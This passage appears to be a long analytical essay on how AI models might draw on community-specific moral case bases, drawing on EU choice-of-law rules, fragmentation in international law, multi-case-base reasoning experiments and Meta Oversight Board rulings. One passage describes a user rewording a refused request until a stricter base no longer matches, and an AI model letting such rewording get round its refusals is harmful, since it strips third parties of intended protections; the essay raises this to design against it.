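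EU divorce law shows how a choice can be unfair even when both countries have a real connection to the couple. Before *Council Regulation (EU) No 1259/2010* (2010), one spouse could hurry to file in a country whose law suited them better. The European Commission warned in its proposal for the regulation (EU Monitor copy) that the other spouse might then face a law they had little connection with. An assistant that followed whichever sibling typed first would likewise encourage siblings to rush to be first.

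Companies might forum shop too. A company could assign people to the case base that produces the fewest complaints, or the fewest refusals that drive away customers, and most users would never notice. Bookman makes a similar point about litigation, where judges often condemn plaintiffs for strategic choices but treat a defendant's equally strategic choices as good lawyering.

### Choice that leaves protections in place

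The European Union's Rome I Regulation offers a compromise between free choice of law and no choice. The parties to a contract can normally choose the law that governs it. But if one of them is a consumer, the choice can't remove protections that the law of the consumer's home country doesn't let them waive. This applies if the business operates in that country or directs its activities there. In practice, the company usually names the law in its standard terms, so the rule mainly protects consumers from the company's choice.

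Suppose an assistant's terms of service select A's case base for everyone. B's judges have decided that an assistant must not steer a grieving person toward expensive funeral services, but A's judges see no harm in it. Under a rule modeled on Rome I, A's cases would apply to a user in B, but the assistant would still have to follow B's decision on funeral services.

Two other provisions of Rome I fit the daughter's letter more closely. If everything else about a contract is in one country, choosing a foreign law doesn't displace that country's non-waivable rules. Under a similar rule, if the daughter, her father and the hospital are all in B, choosing A's base would leave B's most important protections in force. The parties can also change the governing law later, but not in a way that harms the rights of third parties. Her father is a third party to her arrangement with the assistant, so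 a similar rule would protect him even if she had moved to A.

These rules only work if someone has decided which protections users can't waive. Legislators do this for contracts. In a case base, the judges could record whether each verdict protects the user, protects someone else or only expresses what people in the community think proper. Verdicts that protect someone else would still apply after a change of base, while those that only express what is proper would not. Some limits might apply in every base whatever anyone chose, which is the idea behind a shared core.

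Verdicts that protect the user are harder to classify. B's judges might say that the woman should give up her job for her own good and mark this as a protection. If she couldn't waive it, a rule meant to help consumers would bind her to that verdict. Rome I's restriction exists because a customer has little power against a company that writes the contract. This justifies stopping the company from selecting a weaker base for her, but not stopping her from rejecting her own community's advice. So the rule would have to let her waive protection from her own decisions but not protection from the company.

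### Does free choice leave local norms any force?

The simplest argument for letting people choose is that they usually know better than a company which community they belong to. The European Commission (2010) made a related argument about divorce law, expecting that immigrants from outside the EU would integrate more easily if they could replace the law of their nationality with that of their new home. The migrant in A might want the same opportunity, or he might want to keep B's customs, and a connecting factor that someone else applies to him can't allow for both.

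Bookman adds that choice can do some good even when people use it strategically. If several courts are open to a person, at least one is more likely to hear them. Unusual claims can also lead to reform. In 1980, for example, lawyers persuaded an American appeals court to hear a human rights claim from abroad under a long-neglected statute, which inspired many similar cases before later rulings narrowed the law. Similarly, a user may need another base if their local one doesn't account for people like them. If many users left after the same kind of verdict, B's judges would learn that they may disagree with the people they judge for.

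The opposing argument is that a norm has little force if anyone who dislikes it can choose another. Suppose there are ten bases, each with an independent 20% chance of allowing a given request. Someone bound to one base has a 20% chance of approval, while someone who can use any of the ten has a chance of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Real communities agree more often than this assumes, especially about serious harm, so the true figure would be lower. But unrestricted choice still pushes the effective rule toward the most permissive base.

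That base may not be a good one. Kay gives the example of Jefferson County, Mississippi, which became a center of asbestos lawsuits because its judges and juries were known to favor plaintiffs, not because asbestos had done special damage there. Visiting lawyers brought business to a poor area, which gave the county a reason to keep favoring plaintiffs. A community that gained money or influence as more people used its base would have a similar incentive to judge leniently.

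Limiting people to bases with which they have a real connection would reduce forum shopping. The European Union's inheritance rules let people choose only the law of a country whose nationality they hold, partly to stop them from choosing a law that would deprive close relatives of their reserved share of an estate. In the calculation above, a user with a connection to two bases would have a 36% chance of finding one that allows the request, instead of 89%. But the limit would reduce privacy, because the assistant would have to check the connection, and it would give people with several nationalities or languages more choice than their neighbors.

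The objection that local norms lose their force when users can choose a case base is much weaker for verdicts about a user's own life than for verdicts that protect other people. If the woman in B keeps her job after reading A's cases, she has stopped following B's norm, but the judges can still try to persuade her. The difficult cases are decisions about the user's own life that also affect someone else, such as moving away from an aging parent.

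Some users will look for a more permissive base whatever the rules are. If an assistant applied B's verdicts strictly, some would switch to a competitor with no local cases, so a developer can't guarantee the father the protection that B's judges intended. The CJEU's standard for search engines, which accepts serious discouragement where prevention isn't possible, is probably the most that a single company could meet.

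## Fragmentation, and borrowing cases between bases

Assigning a user to the right base doesn't help much if nobody there has judged a question like theirs. A local base keeps a larger community from outvoting a smaller one, but it also limits the smaller community to cases its own members have judged. International lawyers and computer scientists have studied what happens when judgments are spread over separate collections, and both have worked out ways to keep the collections connected.

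### Three costs of division

The most obvious drawback of local bases is thin coverage. Suppose users' questions fall into 1,000 equally common kinds, and each stored case belongs to one of these kinds at random. If community A has 5,000 cases and community B has 500, the chance that a community's base contains at least one case of the same kind as a user's question is 99.3% for A (1 − 0.999^5000) but only 39% for B. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because people ask some questions far more often than others and even a small base covers the common ones. A small community's base mostly lacks rare cases, and those may be where an assistant needs the most guidance.

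Users might not notice that anything was missing, because Chen and Zhang's procedure gives a verdict even when no precedent applies. A user in B could receive a confident answer based on a case about something else.

Dividing a case base can also produce opposite verdicts on similar cases. Where A and B disagree, as they do about the false letter, local bases are meant to allow this. But small bases also diverge by chance. Suppose 70% of people in both communities would say "help" to some request, and each base decides it by the majority of three randomly chosen judges. Each base then has a 22% chance of ending up with "decline", and the two bases contradict each other 34% of the time, although the communities hold the same opinion. With 15 judges each, the bases would still contradict each other about 10% of the time. Nobody can tell from the verdicts alone whether such a conflict comes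 from a difference between the communities or from the random choice of judges.

Finally, a lesson learned in one base may never reach another. Say A's judges hear of a patient who received a letter about an infection, believed he had recovered and stopped taking his medicine. They then let the assistant leave out the diagnosis only if it keeps the instructions about medicines. Community C also allows such letters, but its judges may learn of the danger only when the same thing happens there. The lesson has little to do with A's values, so C would almost certainly want it.

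### How international lawyers answered the worry

International law has no single legislature and no court above all the others. States have made separate bodies of rules for trade, human rights, the environment and the sea, often with their own tribunals. In 2002 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set up a study group to assess how serious a problem this fragmentation was.

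The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) gives its study group's conclusions. It reports that critics feared conflicting rulings, forum shopping and a loss of legal security (being able to predict how the law will treat you). In a much longer study with the same title, the group's chairman, Koskenniemi (2006), adds that specialists tend to make rules knowing relatively little about what neighboring fields are doing. Similarly, a lesson learned in one local case base may not reach the others.

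His clearest example of opposite rulings concerns a state's responsibility for fighters it supports abroad. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the acts of the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and equipped, because it had not exercised "effective control" over them. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered Serbia-Montenegro's responsibility for Bosnian Serb militia. It found the "effective control" test too demanding and replaced it with "overall control".

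According to Koskenniemi, this kind of conflict is harmful because people can no longer plan around the law and their rights depend on which court hears their case. But he also mentions commentators who see no conflict, because the facts of the two cases differed. The same argument would arise with case bases, since two verdicts contradict each other only if the cases are alike in the ways that matter.

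The study group replied that divergence is normal and that lawyers can manage it. Special rules usually arise because people in different fields or regions want different things, and a law that ignored those differences would be unacceptable. When rules conflict, lawyers have long-standing techniques for relating them to one another, and two of these would suit case bases well.

Harmonization means interpreting several rules on the same issue as compatible wherever possible. Suppose A's judges approved a letter for a father who had asked not to hear bad news, and B's judges refused one for a father who had said nothing. Both verdicts could follow from respect for each father's wishes, and recording those wishes as a key dimension would remove the apparent conflict.

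The other technique is known by its Latin name, *lex specialis*. The more specific rule takes priority because it usually fits the circumstances better. The general rule doesn't disappear, though. It still guides how lawyers read the specific one, and it applies in full to situations that the specific one doesn't cover. An assistant could likewise follow B's cases wherever B has judged something similar and turn to a wider collection for the rest. (International law also has a few rules that no special rule can override, much like limits that bind every local base.)

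Koskenniemi concludes that the splitting of the law's content poses no very serious danger to legal practice, but that may be too reassuring for case bases. Nearly all the specialized fields he discusses accept the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how to interpret treaties, so their lawyers can argue within a common framework. Courts also publish their reasons, whereas two bases that store only verdicts offer very little to harmonize. The Commission also deliberately left aside the question A and B would most want answered, which institution should prevail over the other.

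Even among lawyers, harmonization can resolve apparent conflicts but not genuine ones, as Koskenniemi notes, quoting the legal scholar Christopher Borgen. He adds that a compromise may sacrifice the interests of whoever has less bargaining power. If a company "harmonized" A's and B's verdicts on the false letter, B would probably have to give way.

### How one base can borrow from another

Computer scientists reached a similar arrangement from a more practical direction. Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by finding similar old ones and adjusting their solutions. Most such programs draw on a single case base. Leake and Sooriamurthi (2002), in *Managing Multiple Case Bases*, describe how a program could draw on several, each built for a somewhat different task or place. They call this multi-case-base reasoning, and it adds four operations:

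- **Dispatching** decides which base or bases receive the question.
- **Case selection** decides which of the returned cases to use, such as the closest one or all those within some distance.
- **Solution merging** combines the answers, for example by averaging predicted prices.
- **Cross-case-base adaptation** adjusts an outside answer for the difference between the two settings, as when a price in dollars has to become a price in euros.

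A company could instead merge all the cases permanently, but Leake and Sooriamurthi give several reasons not to. Some owners won't give up their cases. Separate owners can each keep their own collection up to date, which benefits everyone who consults it. A collection may also reflect local conditions that nobody wrote down because everyone there took them for granted. This last reason matters a great deal for moral cases. A's judges may approve of silence partly because families in A always nurse their dying at home, and no individual case would mention that.

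The simplest form of dispatching uses a threshold. The program measures the average distance from the new problem to its k nearest local cases, d_L, and to the k nearest cases in the outside base, d_E. It then compares them with a fixed threshold, T:

- If d_L ≤ T, it answers from the local base.
- If d_L > T and d_E < d_L, it answers from the outside base.
- If d_L > T but the outside cases are no closer, it answers from the local base after all.

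The table applies this rule to four requests from users in B, with invented distances, k = 3 and T = 0.30.

| Request | Distance to B's cases | Distance to A's cases | Base used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the hospital's letter without the diagnosis | 0.14 | 0.06 | B |
| Advise on talking to a dying father who asks no questions | 0.48 | 0.16 | A |
| Advise on raising money online for his care without telling him | 0.50 | 0.62 | B |
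| Write a voice message in which a "doctor" tells him he has an infection | 0.33 | 0.20 | A |

For the letter, A's cases are closer, but B's are close enough, so B's verdict stands. A pooled search would have returned A's cases first. For the conversation with the father, B has no suitable cases, so the assistant can use what A's judges have worked out. So far the rule does what a defender of local bases would want.

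Neither community has judged anything like the request about raising money, yet the rule still produces an answer from B's distant cases. To avoid this, the assistant could use a second, higher threshold to detect when both bases are too far from a request to use.

The voice message is more worrying because people in B who object to a false letter would surely object to a false recording too. But the wording differs enough to put the request just over the threshold, so the assistant consults A and helps. A daughter who had already been refused could reword her request until B's cases no longer looked similar, which would be forum shopping without changing any setting. Measuring distance by the key dimensions of a case, such as whether someone deceives a patient, would be safer than measuring it by wording.

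The result depends heavily on the threshold T. Leake and Sooriamurthi's *Automatically Selecting Strategies for Multi-Case-Base Reasoning* (2002) gives a way to set this threshold from test problems with known answers. The program solves each test problem in both bases and scores the results. It then tries zero, infinity, and a value between each pair of neighboring local distances, and keeps the threshold with the highest total score.

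For example, suppose four test problems have local distances of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. The local base solves only the first two, and the outside base solves all but the second. Using only the outside base gives three correct answers, and using only the local base gives two. A threshold of 0.30 gives four, because the two nearest problems stay with the local base and the other two go to the outside base.

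With several outside bases, the program can instead record how well each base did on each test problem. For a new problem, it finds the k most similar test problems and uses the base with the highest average performance on them. It could therefore learn that B tends to agree with A about money and with C about illness, which can't be represented by a single threshold.

### The experiments on house prices

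Leake and Sooriamurthi tested these methods by predicting median house prices from 22,784 cases in the 1990 US census, divided by state. They chose one state as the local base and discarded nearly all of its cases to imitate a new base. Other states kept all of theirs. The program predicted each price from the three most similar cases, and they counted a prediction as correct if it was within 20% of the true price.

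In one test, the local base had five cases from Alabama and the outside base had all 471 from Kentucky. Sending about 60% of the problems to the Kentucky base worked noticeably better than relying on the five local cases.

Adapting the borrowed prices was less reliable. One method took the most similar Kentucky case, estimated what the same housing would cost using the Alabama cases, and used the ratio as a conversion rate. If a Kentucky price of $50,000 corresponded to $55,000 in Alabama, the program would raise its Kentucky estimate by 10%. In this test, the method did worse than using Kentucky's prices unchanged. The conversion rate was probably little better than a guess because it was based on only five Alabama cases.

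Another set of tests used Indiana as the local state, and the sparsest version kept 1% of 590 cases, or about six. When the outside bases came from Illinois, Kentucky and Ohio, states with housing markets like Indiana's, even choosing a base and an adaptation method at random did about as well as using the local cases alone, and sometimes better. When the outside bases came from Florida, Illinois and Nevada, random choice did much worse. A program that had used test problems to learn where to send each question did well with both sets of bases, coming close to the best fixed choice.

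With one test problem, the program did worse than the local base alone, but with two it did better on average. With 30, it reached 96% of the performance it would have had with every Indiana case available for calibration. This doesn't mean that 96% of its predictions were correct. The advantage of borrowing shrank as the local base grew, and the program adjusted by sending more problems to the local base.

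Thirty calibration cases is a lot compared with the local base, which had only about six. The calibration cases came from Indiana and had known prices, so they could have been added to the local base, which would then hold about 6% of Indiana's cases instead of 1%. The comparison with the local base alone didn't include this option, and borrowing helped less when the local base was that large. A community that can collect 30 more judgments faces the same choice between using them to calibrate its borrowing and adding them to its own base.

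The experiments did not settle whether borrowing is only a substitute for merging, useful when the cases can't all be put in one place. A 2003 follow-up tested this and found that selective borrowing could be more accurate than merging everything when the outside setting was similar to the local one but not identical. This was true even when the program adapted the outside cases before merging them.

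The proposed explanation is that similarity of problem and similarity of setting can conflict. A program searching a merged base favors the case with the most similar problem, wherever it comes from. But a local case with a slightly less similar problem may be a better guide, because its solution comes from the right setting. With separate bases, the program can weigh the two kinds of similarity against each other. For the false letter, it can then choose B's somewhat more distant cases over A's nearly identical ones. A single collection could give the same result if each case were labeled with its source.

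### Later tests with language models

Designers of modern systems that supply a language model with documents face a similar choice between one big index and several smaller ones. *Federated Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes federated systems, in which each participant keeps its own collection and a central server coordinates the search. Some of these systems pick a few relevant collections for each question, which is a form of dispatching. Others focus on keeping the contents private.

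*DFAMS* (2025) argues against putting every document into one index because searching it takes a lot of resources and the owners may lose control of their data. The paper also warns that some federated methods struggle to find connections between sources. So lessons can still fail to spread between separate collections, even when a server can access all of them.

The best recent parallel to the 2003 result comes from historical research. Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026), in *ORDER*, used 875 questions about French sources from 1887, each requiring evidence from two of three collections. Two were newspapers with opposing politics, and the third was the record of parliamentary debates, which was more than 30 times larger than both newspapers combined. When results from all three were ranked together, the debates supplied 80.6% of the top three results even for questions answerable only from the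 newspapers.

Pellet and colleagues trained a small program to predict whether a question needed the debates, and it was right 98.9% of the time. The system then took an equal number of documents from each collection in use. The two changes together raised the share of needed documents in the top three results from 37.7% to 53.7%, and the share of correct answers from 31.0% to 48.1%.

This is good evidence that a large collection can crowd out smaller ones, and that a system can prevent this without giving up the large one. It is weaker evidence that the same holds for moral case bases. The program learned from 437 questions for which the right sources were already known, and every question needed two sources, which favors an equal split. The program also used the documents to inform an answer, rather than counting them as votes. In a binding vote, an equal split would still leave A and B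 deadlocked.

Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tested borrowing between cultures in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*. They gave four language models 12 examples from one Arab country, on subjects such as food, family relationships and funerals, and then tested the models on questions from 13 Arab countries. The table shows how much simply putting the examples in the prompt changed multiple-choice scores, averaged over the countries that supplied the examples.

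| Model | Score without examples | Change with 12 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.7% | +17.7 points |
| Gemma-2 9B | 34.6% | +3.6 points |
| SILMA 9B | 70.8% | +0.5 points |
| ALLaM 7B | 69.9% | −14.9 points |

Borrowed examples raised one model's score a lot but badly lowered that of ALLaM, a model built for Arabic. ALLaM did worse with examples from any of the 13 countries, and lost 25 points with those from Egypt. Across all the models and methods, examples from Egypt helped less than those from Syria, Jordan or the United Arab Emirates, although Egypt produces far more online material than the Emirates, so the community with the most cases isn't necessarily the best one to borrow from.

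It is unclear how much cultural knowledge the models borrowed. Almheiri and colleagues found that examples from Indonesia and the United States could match or beat Arab ones on the multiple-choice questions. They interpret this as evidence that cultural knowledge carries over widely. But the examples may instead have taught the models how to handle that type of question, which would also explain why the weaker models gained most. The questions also covered matters with correct answers, such as what people in a given country usually do, so the experiment offers little evidence about borrowing judgments on what people should do.

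A model that reads cases from several places can also mix them up. *CrossLex* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, asks about the same legal problem under the rules of different jurisdictions, including China and California. Its wrong answers include rules from the wrong jurisdiction. To build the test, the researchers matched rules by the problem they address, even where the legal terms differed. Matching moral cases this way would help with the false voice message, which poses the same problem as the false letter in different words, but the assistant would still have to keep track of whose verdict it was reading.

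### Why a verdict is harder to convert than a price

Leake and Sooriamurthi could calibrate their program because the census recorded the true prices. The program could therefore detect when Ohio's cases gave a poor estimate for Indiana. Nobody has a comparable record of correct moral verdicts.

A developer could use the judgments of B's own members instead. These may be mistaken, but a local base is supposed to capture them, so they are a reasonable standard for deciding where to borrow. The developer could ask B's judges 30 questions that A's judges had already answered and count how often the two groups agreed. If they agreed on 24, the true rate of agreement could be from about 60% to 90%. B would also be borrowing on subjects its judges had not considered, where the rate might be different, since two communities that agree about wills may disagree about funerals.

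Even a good estimate of how often A and B agree wouldn't let a developer convert A's verdicts into B's. Suppose the developer notices that B's judges usually reverse A's verdicts on requests to hide a diagnosis, and programs the assistant to do the same. A's judges then consider the daughter who wants to hide the illness so that her father will sign over his house, and their verdict is "refuse". The assistant reverses it and helps a daughter in B do the same thing, although this is the one deception that both communities condemn.

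Some differences might be easier to adjust for. If B's judges were stricter and rated every reply about one point lower than A's did on Feng and colleagues' five-point scale, a developer could subtract a point from A's ratings, much as the program scaled Kentucky's prices. This wouldn't work where the two communities care about different facts, because the gap between their ratings would then vary from case to case.

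International lawyers have found that even identical rules don't always transfer from one treaty to another. When Ireland challenged the operation of a British nuclear plant at Sellafield, the dispute came up under three sets of treaties. Koskenniemi reports the tribunal's view that similar or identical provisions in different treaties can apply differently because each treaty has its own context and purpose. Likewise, the verdict "help with the letter" could mean something different in B if families there don't nurse their dying at home.

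A base can therefore borrow facts, key dimensions and practical advice more safely than verdicts. The discovery that patients may stop taking their medicine is useful in any community that allows the letters. So are key dimensions, since B's judges can decide for themselves how much a newly noticed fact should count. Practical advice on talking to a dying parent also carries over fairly well, although it may contain assumptions that B doesn't share.

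An assistant that borrows a verdict should treat it as persuasive rather than binding, even when it comes from the same region. In a case decided in 1950, Colombia argued that a Latin American rule on diplomatic asylum bound Peru whether or not Peru had accepted it. According to Koskenniemi, the International Court of Justice treated this as a claim about custom and rejected it for lack of evidence. A developer who applies a neighbor's verdicts in B should likewise have evidence that people in B accept them.

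Thin coverage would make B borrow very often. In the example with 1,000 kinds of question, B's 500 cases leave about 61% of questions without a match, and A's base has a match for nearly all of those. If borrowed verdicts were binding, A's judges would decide about 60% of the questions that people in B ask, so B would mostly follow A's norms despite having its own base.

A developer could set the threshold according to what is at stake. The assistant might borrow freely when a user wants practical advice, but not rely on A's permission to do something to a third person when B hasn't judged the matter. That would prevent the false voice message. It would also make the assistant more cautious in small communities than in large ones, and refusing a request can also wrong a family.

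Borrowing can show a small community, B, what to judge next. Leake and Sooriamurthi point out that a program which borrows only when necessary will collect the cases its users need. A list of the questions that the assistant most often sends from B to another community's base, A, would show B's judges where their own base has the fewest relevant cases. They should judge those questions before seeing A's answers, since they may otherwise just adopt them.

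## How Meta's Oversight Board applied global rules in regional context

A company can start with one body of decisions for everyone and ask its judges to read each case in local context, instead of starting with separate case bases and connecting them through borrowing. Meta's Oversight Board has worked this way since it selected its first cases in October 2020. Its members rule on what people may post, not on how an AI should answer, but they face the same questions about which norms count and how widely a ruling applies.

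### One seat for the region

The Oversight Board had 21 members in December 2025, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its report on its first five years. Under its bylaws (2025), the membership should cover seven regions: the United States and Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean, Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, Central and South Asia, and Asia Pacific and Oceania. A panel of five members hears a standard case, and at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. The panel's draft decision then goes to all the members, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.

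Every panel includes someone from the region concerned, but members from that region rarely have a majority. If each region has three of the 21 members, one seat goes to the region concerned, and staff fill the other four at random, members from the region would have a majority on only about 3% of panels. The regional member also doesn't have to know the country, so someone from Ghana could fill the seat in a Kenyan case without ever having heard the word in dispute.

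Facebook, as Meta was then called, accepted in its *Draft Charter* (2019) that the Board couldn't include people from every country, language group and culture, and suggested consulting outside experts. Panels can now ask linguists and other researchers about a phrase or a custom, order translations and read comments from the public. The Board keeps the names of panel members secret, partly for their safety. Judges in a local case base might need the same protection if they ruled on religion or sexuality.

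### Meta's rules and human rights law

Board members first ask whether a decision followed Meta's own policies and values, and then whether it respected international human rights law. In a discussion published by Lawfare, a member compared Meta's policies to statutes. The Board can rule against Meta even when it applied a policy perfectly, because the policy itself may violate human rights norms.

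The main source is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. It sets three conditions for restricting speech. The rule must be clear and accessible (legality), pursue an accepted aim, such as protecting other people's rights (legitimate aim), and restrict speech no more than that aim requires (necessity and proportionality).

Governments wrote these conditions to bind themselves, and the Oversight Board admits that applying them to a company takes some "interpretation and imagination". It values them because they support decisions that can apply in every country. The Board doesn't enforce national law, but Meta may still block a restored post in countries where the law requires it. Local facts can change how a rule applies to a post, but the rule is the same in every country.

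### How far a ruling reaches

Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023) and its bylaws, a decision has a different force depending on what it is applied to.

| What the decision is applied to | Its force |
|---|---|
| The post itself | Binding. Meta must act within seven days unless that could break the law |
| Identical content with parallel context | Meta must check whether it can apply the ruling and, if so, do it promptly |
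| A later case with substantially similar facts or policies | "Highly persuasive" for the Board |
| Meta's policies | Recommendations only. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days |

In January 2021 the Board overturned the removal of a post from Myanmar about Muslims. Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Uyghur Muslims* (2020, later updated) reports that the company restored the post and began doing the same for identical content in parallel contexts, including future posts. The context must be parallel because the same picture can be an insult in one post and part of a complaint about that insult in another.

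The Board treats its past rulings as persuasive precedents but can depart from them. Members choose cases partly for their potential to guide later decisions. The Board publishes its full decisions, including any dissenting views, so later panels can see the reasons for a past ruling and the objections to it.

### A national tradition and a global rule

In December 2020 a Facebook user in the Netherlands posted a 17-second video of a young child meeting Sinterklaas, the Dutch Saint Nicholas, and two of his helpers, each called Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete. The helpers were white adults with blackened faces and Afro wigs. Facebook, which had banned blackface worldwide four months earlier, removed the video the day after it was posted. According to Meta's *Case on depiction of Zwarte Piet*, the Oversight Board upheld the removal on April 13, 2021.

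*Depiction of Zwarte Piet* explains why the Oversight Board's members disagreed. They accepted that the user meant no harm and that many Dutch people enjoy the tradition without apparent racist intent. But the majority relied on evidence from the Netherlands. The Dutch Ombudsman for Children had found that portrayals of the character can contribute to the bullying and exclusion of Black children, and some were reportedly afraid to go to school during the festival. The majority thought many such posts together would create a degrading environment for Black people, even if one family video did little harm. They also noted that the user could still share a version of the tradition without blackface.

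The minority thought nobody had shown that posts like this one caused the harm. They found it hard to distinguish a rule against cumulative harm from a rule against offending people. Facebook had consulted more than 60 experts and organizations about harmful stereotypes, but the minority wanted to know how many were in countries that celebrate Sinterklaas. They also worried that Facebook might distort or even replace a debate the Dutch were already having.

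A separate Dutch case base wouldn't have avoided the dispute, because Dutch people disagreed with one another. If all Dutch adults had voted, Black residents would have been a small minority, as Black Poles would be in a vote on the word "murzyn". The global rule protected them without requiring a local majority.

It also gave outsiders considerable influence. Of the 22 public comments, 15 came from the United States and Canada and seven from Europe. The Board accepted that human rights law would protect this video from a government ban. The majority therefore let Meta apply a stricter rule in the Netherlands than the Dutch state could have imposed, partly because each user's intentions are hard to judge on such a large platform and a general rule is easier to enforce.

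### Nearly the same word in two countries

In May 2021 a user in South Africa argued on Facebook that Black people there had become poorer since 1994, and mocked those who thought living among white people raised their status. The post ended with several insults, including a word widely seen as the country's most charged racial slur. Facebook removed the post, and the Oversight Board upheld the removal in *South Africa slurs*.

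The members gave great weight to the word's history under apartheid, and noted that the user could have made the same political argument without the word. But a few members found the user persuasive in saying that the post was meant to make a group examine its own attitudes. A few also thought that Meta's exception for slurs people use about themselves should have applied. Most disagreed, because the user wrote "you" throughout and never claimed to belong to the group.

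The Board had earlier restored a post from India containing a word nearly identical to the one in the South African case, with the same Arabic origin. Facebook had read the word as "non-believers" and removed the post as a veiled threat, not for using a slur. A search based on wording could easily return the Indian case as a close match for the South African one, but the Indian decision would not show whether the word was a slur in South Africa.

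Facebook had more local help with its ban on the slur than with the exceptions. It discussed the slur with South African civil society groups in 2019, but when it consulted people about the exception for reclaimed slurs, only two of the 62 experts and organizations it listed were from Africa. Local judges should therefore help decide when a rule doesn't apply, as well as what it forbids.

A global rule can also lead a company to misread a word that people use in many countries. "Shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", once led to more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word. Meta treated it as praise whenever it appeared with the name of someone on its list of dangerous people. In 2024 the Oversight Board advised Meta to stop removing such posts automatically, because the word has many meanings and isn't always praise. After Meta adopted most of the advice, the Board's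 data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word was 19.5% higher.

### Fluent reviewers can still be wrong

Facebook made such a mistake in Myanmar even though its reviewers spoke the language. In April 2021, two months after a military coup, a user posted ideas for cutting off the regime's money. The post, which had about 500,000 views, included a curse that could refer either to China or to Chinese people, since Burmese uses the same word for both. Four reviewers, all from Facebook's Burmese team, judged the post or a copy of it to be hate speech against Chinese people.

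In *Myanmar bot*, the Oversight Board overturned the removal of a post. It had asked two Burmese speakers, one inside Myanmar and one outside, and neither doubted that the word at issue meant the Chinese state. The sentence containing it was about Chinese financial policy in Hong Kong, and none of the many people who viewed the post had reported it.

Facebook had an unpublished policy of treating the phrase as an attack on people unless the user made clear that it meant only the state. The reviewers may therefore have known both meanings and removed the post to follow this policy. The Board questioned the company's guidance and training, and recommended giving reviewers the internal rules in the language they work in.

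Facebook also cited the Zwarte Piet decision as a precedent, arguing that both cases involved hate speech based on race or ethnicity and repeating the majority's point about accumulating harm. The Oversight Board rejected the comparison because the Dutch video clearly broke an existing rule, while the Burmese post broke none. In Chen and Zhang's procedure, someone would have to mark the Dutch case "doesn't apply" at the selection stage. A description as broad as "hate speech" makes this harder because it doesn't show how the two cases differ.

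Arabic-speaking reviewers made a similar mistake in the case behind the 2022 decision *Reclaiming Arabic words*. An Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture had posted pictures of words used to insult effeminate men. The caption explained, in Arabic and English, that the aim was to reclaim the words, which Meta's rules allowed. Over five reviews, the reviewers left the post up, removed it, restored it, removed it again and kept it down. Meta confirmed that they all spoke fluent Arabic. Three of the five reviews went against the post, so a majority vote would have produced the wrong answer.

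Meta couldn't explain the errors to the Oversight Board because its reviewers don't record their reasons. The reviewers' guidance was in English, and the Board recommended translating it into the Arabic dialects they use. Meta restored the post only after an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. The Board pointed out that this is less likely to happen for posts in other languages or from groups with few members at Meta.

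A developer who recruits judges in community B could make the same mistakes. If the instructions are in English and tell judges to refuse whenever they are unsure, the case base may fill with refusals that people in B wouldn't choose.

### A local entry that went out of date

In the dispute over "tugeges", a Kikuyu word that Meta listed as a slur for 18 months, the problem was the local entry itself. In early 2025, a Kenyan user used the word in a comment about a politician's support for a candidate to lead the African Union Commission. Meta's software, which was already searching for listed slurs in Swahili markets because of the 2027 election, automatically deleted the comment. A moderator upheld the removal on appeal.

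The Oversight Board asked Meta about the word's listing in June 2025, after experts had described its broader uses. In July, those questions led Meta to delist the word and restore the comment, months before the Board set a precedent by publishing its ruling on December 9.

Better local advice in 2024 might not have prevented the error. In September 2023, Kenya's official agency for social cohesion said it had no plans to ban the word. In June 2024, the agency warned that the word was hurtful and dehumanizing but didn't include it in its lexicon of hate speech. The Board thought the word might have stopped qualifying as a slur by the time Meta listed it.

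The Board, a global body, thus corrected an entry that was supposed to contain local knowledge. It could do so because one user appealed and the Board chose the case. Many other outdated entries could remain if the people they affect don't appeal, which is a reason to combine appeals with regular audits.

### Advice on taking Community Notes abroad

In the Community Notes program, users write short notes that add context to posts, and other users rate them. An algorithm publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta announced the program for the United States in January 2025, when it also ended fact-checking by outside organizations there. Meta did not consult the Board first, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*, but it later asked the Board which countries to leave out of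 an expansion.

The Oversight Board answered on March 26, 2026, in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. The table lists the main conditions the Board wants Meta to consider.

| Condition in the country | Advice | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out until Meta can show that it protects contributors | Retaliation against people who write notes |
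| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first | Organized accounts that imitate agreement |
| Crisis or long conflict | Do not launch | Propaganda and slow corrections |
| Major election with serious risks that Meta can't reduce | Do not launch before or during it | Misleading notes |
| Languages that the program can't handle | Delay | Some language groups get few notes |
| Divisions too complex for a single scale | Extreme caution, with testing first | Majorities agree on notes that harm minorities |
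| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out | Too narrow a group of contributors |

A case base could use a similar algorithm instead of a majority vote, and count a verdict only if communities that usually disagree accept it. This would stop A from outvoting B. But the concern about complex divisions also applies here. The algorithm that the social network X uses assumes that a single scale can represent people's disagreements, and the Board had no information suggesting that Meta's would differ. Suppose the scale separates the supporters of two large parties, and both groups believe the same falsehood about a small religious minority. A note that repeats the falsehood would appear to have unusually broad support.

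The Oversight Board also warns that "helpful" may mean different things to people in different places, especially in translation. If a developer asked people in several languages how "appropriate" a reply is, as in Feng and colleagues' design, differences in their ratings might come from the translation instead of their moral views.

The Board advised Meta to weigh harm that the program might cause more heavily than its failure to correct misinformation. But the Board had seen only limited, confidential figures from the United States, so much of its advice depends on tests that Meta has yet to run or publish. The Board also asked Meta to report every six months on how it applies the criteria. Meta says in its *Community Notes PAO* (2025), last updated in June 2026, that it will implement this recommendation "in part". It promises to consider the criteria and keep the Board informed, but leaves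 the form and content of the reports for later discussion.

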